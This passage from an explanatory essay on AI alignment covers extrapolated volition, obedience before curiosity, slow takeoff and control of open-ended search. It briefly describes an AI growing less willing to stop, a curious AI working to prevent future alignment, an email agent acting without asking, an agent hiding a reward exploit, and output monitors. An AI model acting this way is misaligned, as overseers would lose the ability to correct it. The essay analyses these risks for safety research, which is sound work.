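A designer could instead define the objective as whatever people would endorse if they were better informed and had thought longer. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this, *coherent extrapolated volition*, in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agreed. If people would on reflection reject a world of noise or elaborate misery, the AI should reject it too, and no one would have to list every bad world in advance.

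Alexander likes a similar idea because it leaves room for moral progress. He imagines an AI that follows what Fyodor Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa and Peter Singer would jointly think if they were superintelligent, unbiased and fully informed, and that favours human freedom where they disagree. But he says developers should not start with such an AI, because they would get it wrong.

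The main difficulty is that people can compare an AI's plan with what they want now, but not with what they would want after centuries of reflection. If the AI proposed something that horrified them, it could say that wiser people would approve, and they couldn't tell whether that was true or the AI had made a mistake in working out their wishes. People might also reach different conclusions depending on where they started, and someone would have to decide how to combine them.

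On LessWrong, sbenthall hoped the depth formulas would favour extrapolated volition, but a commenter noted that some people think the best outcome would be huge numbers of tiny, happy beings. sbenthall replied that missing such a simple outcome would be a problem if the process of working out what is moral ever finishes. The commenter then gave the example of a universe full of very happy kittens, and said that a machine rewarded for depth would try to create something much more complicated. Rewarding complexity can therefore conflict with reflection about what is moral, and a designer who combined them would have to choose which one could overrule the other.

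### Should obedience come before curiosity?

Alexander recommends making an AI follow orders before giving it any larger purpose. If Musk built an obedient AI, he could order it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he instead made curiosity its basic goal from the start, he could not change his mind later.

Obedience would also help with research on making later systems safe. One plan is to ask an AI slightly smarter than people to work out how to align its successors. An obedient AI would do this work, but a curious one might prefer to study insects, or find it just as interesting to work out how to prevent future AIs from ever being aligned.

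The argument depends on the AI treating curiosity as an instruction it can drop. If developers later trained it to value curiosity for its own sake, it might become less willing to stop. An AI can also disobey for ordinary reasons, as the email agent did when it lost its instruction to ask first. Alexander wrote in 2023 that researchers were still trying to get AIs to follow orders at all.

It also matters who gives the orders. Alexander thinks obedience might lead to a world in which many people direct many AIs towards different ends, and he expects keeping that possibility open to go better than choosing a single goal for the future now. But if one person controlled an AI much stronger than everyone else's, the ability to correct it would protect that person more than anybody else.

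### Would a slow takeoff leave time for correction?

How much any of these methods can achieve depends partly on how quickly AI becomes more powerful, known as the speed of *takeoff*. Sbenthall's last formula needed a description of humanity, which might be incomplete. The author thought missing information would be a serious problem only in a fast takeoff, because in a slower one people could correct errors as the machine's capacity grew. The author compared this to ordinary politics, in which powerful institutions act on their best current theories and sometimes have to revise them.

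A commenter asked how anyone would find the errors. People would have no better version to compare the machine with, because if they had one, they would already be using it. They would notice large and obvious mistakes but miss many of the ones that lead to catastrophe.

The commenter's argument is too strong as a general rule. Whidden didn't need a perfect measure of exploration to see that his agent was stuck, and people often recognise a failure long before they know the right answer. But some errors can't be seen until a system is capable enough to exploit them. An agent rewarded for compression progress might look like an enthusiastic astronomer until it could build an encryption device. A slow takeoff would give people more time between the agent's discovery of such an exploit and any serious harm, provided they were watching for it and the agent had no reason to hide it.

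### Control and creativity

Even a cooperative system can lose its usefulness if people correct it too tightly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including discoveries that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which makes discoveries less likely. Nobody knows how to get most of the free society's benefits with little of its risk.

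In 2020, the researchers proposed experiments that could show how far people can steer an open-ended search:

- Run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue each copy with different random events. If the copies end up far apart, watching one says little about what the others will do.
- Tell a second program exactly what outcome is wanted, and train it to set the search's incentives. This leaves out the problem of describing what people want, but would test whether the search can be steered at all.
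- Try to fill a chosen set of categories with good solutions without ever finding a strong solution in a forbidden set.
- Develop automatic ways to explain new kinds of AI, because a search might invent designs faster than people could study them by hand.
- Find out which kinds of human input help most, and whether a model of human preferences could supply the rest.
- Evolve agents in a simple simulation and test them in a more accurate one, to see which behaviours fail when conditions change.

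Research in 2025 and 2026 has made some progress on the question about human input. Mishra and colleagues' comparison suggests that a language model's ratings could replace people's average ratings, although they did not use the models to guide a search. SAHOO's limit on goal drift is one way to decide when to stop a system.

In their 2026 paper, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, setting some rules that the system may never break, and having lightweight monitors screen every output and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. They also propose overseers that keep learning alongside the system. They describe these as research directions rather than complete solutions, and call the risks underexplored.

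One of their proposals is a *complexity budget*, which limits how much each new product can differ from the last. Like the speed limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, it gives people a chance to respond before the system has moved too far. But many small steps can add up to a large change, so the budget also has to give people enough time to understand each step.

Sheth and colleagues argue that no system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with examples but do not prove it. Better tools might sometimes improve two without harming the third, as when automatic checks let FunSearch test unfamiliar mathematical constructions quickly. The conflict is worse where no such check exists. A drug-discovery system might propose thousands of new molecules in a day, but finding out whether one of them causes harm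 with long-term use can take a decade.
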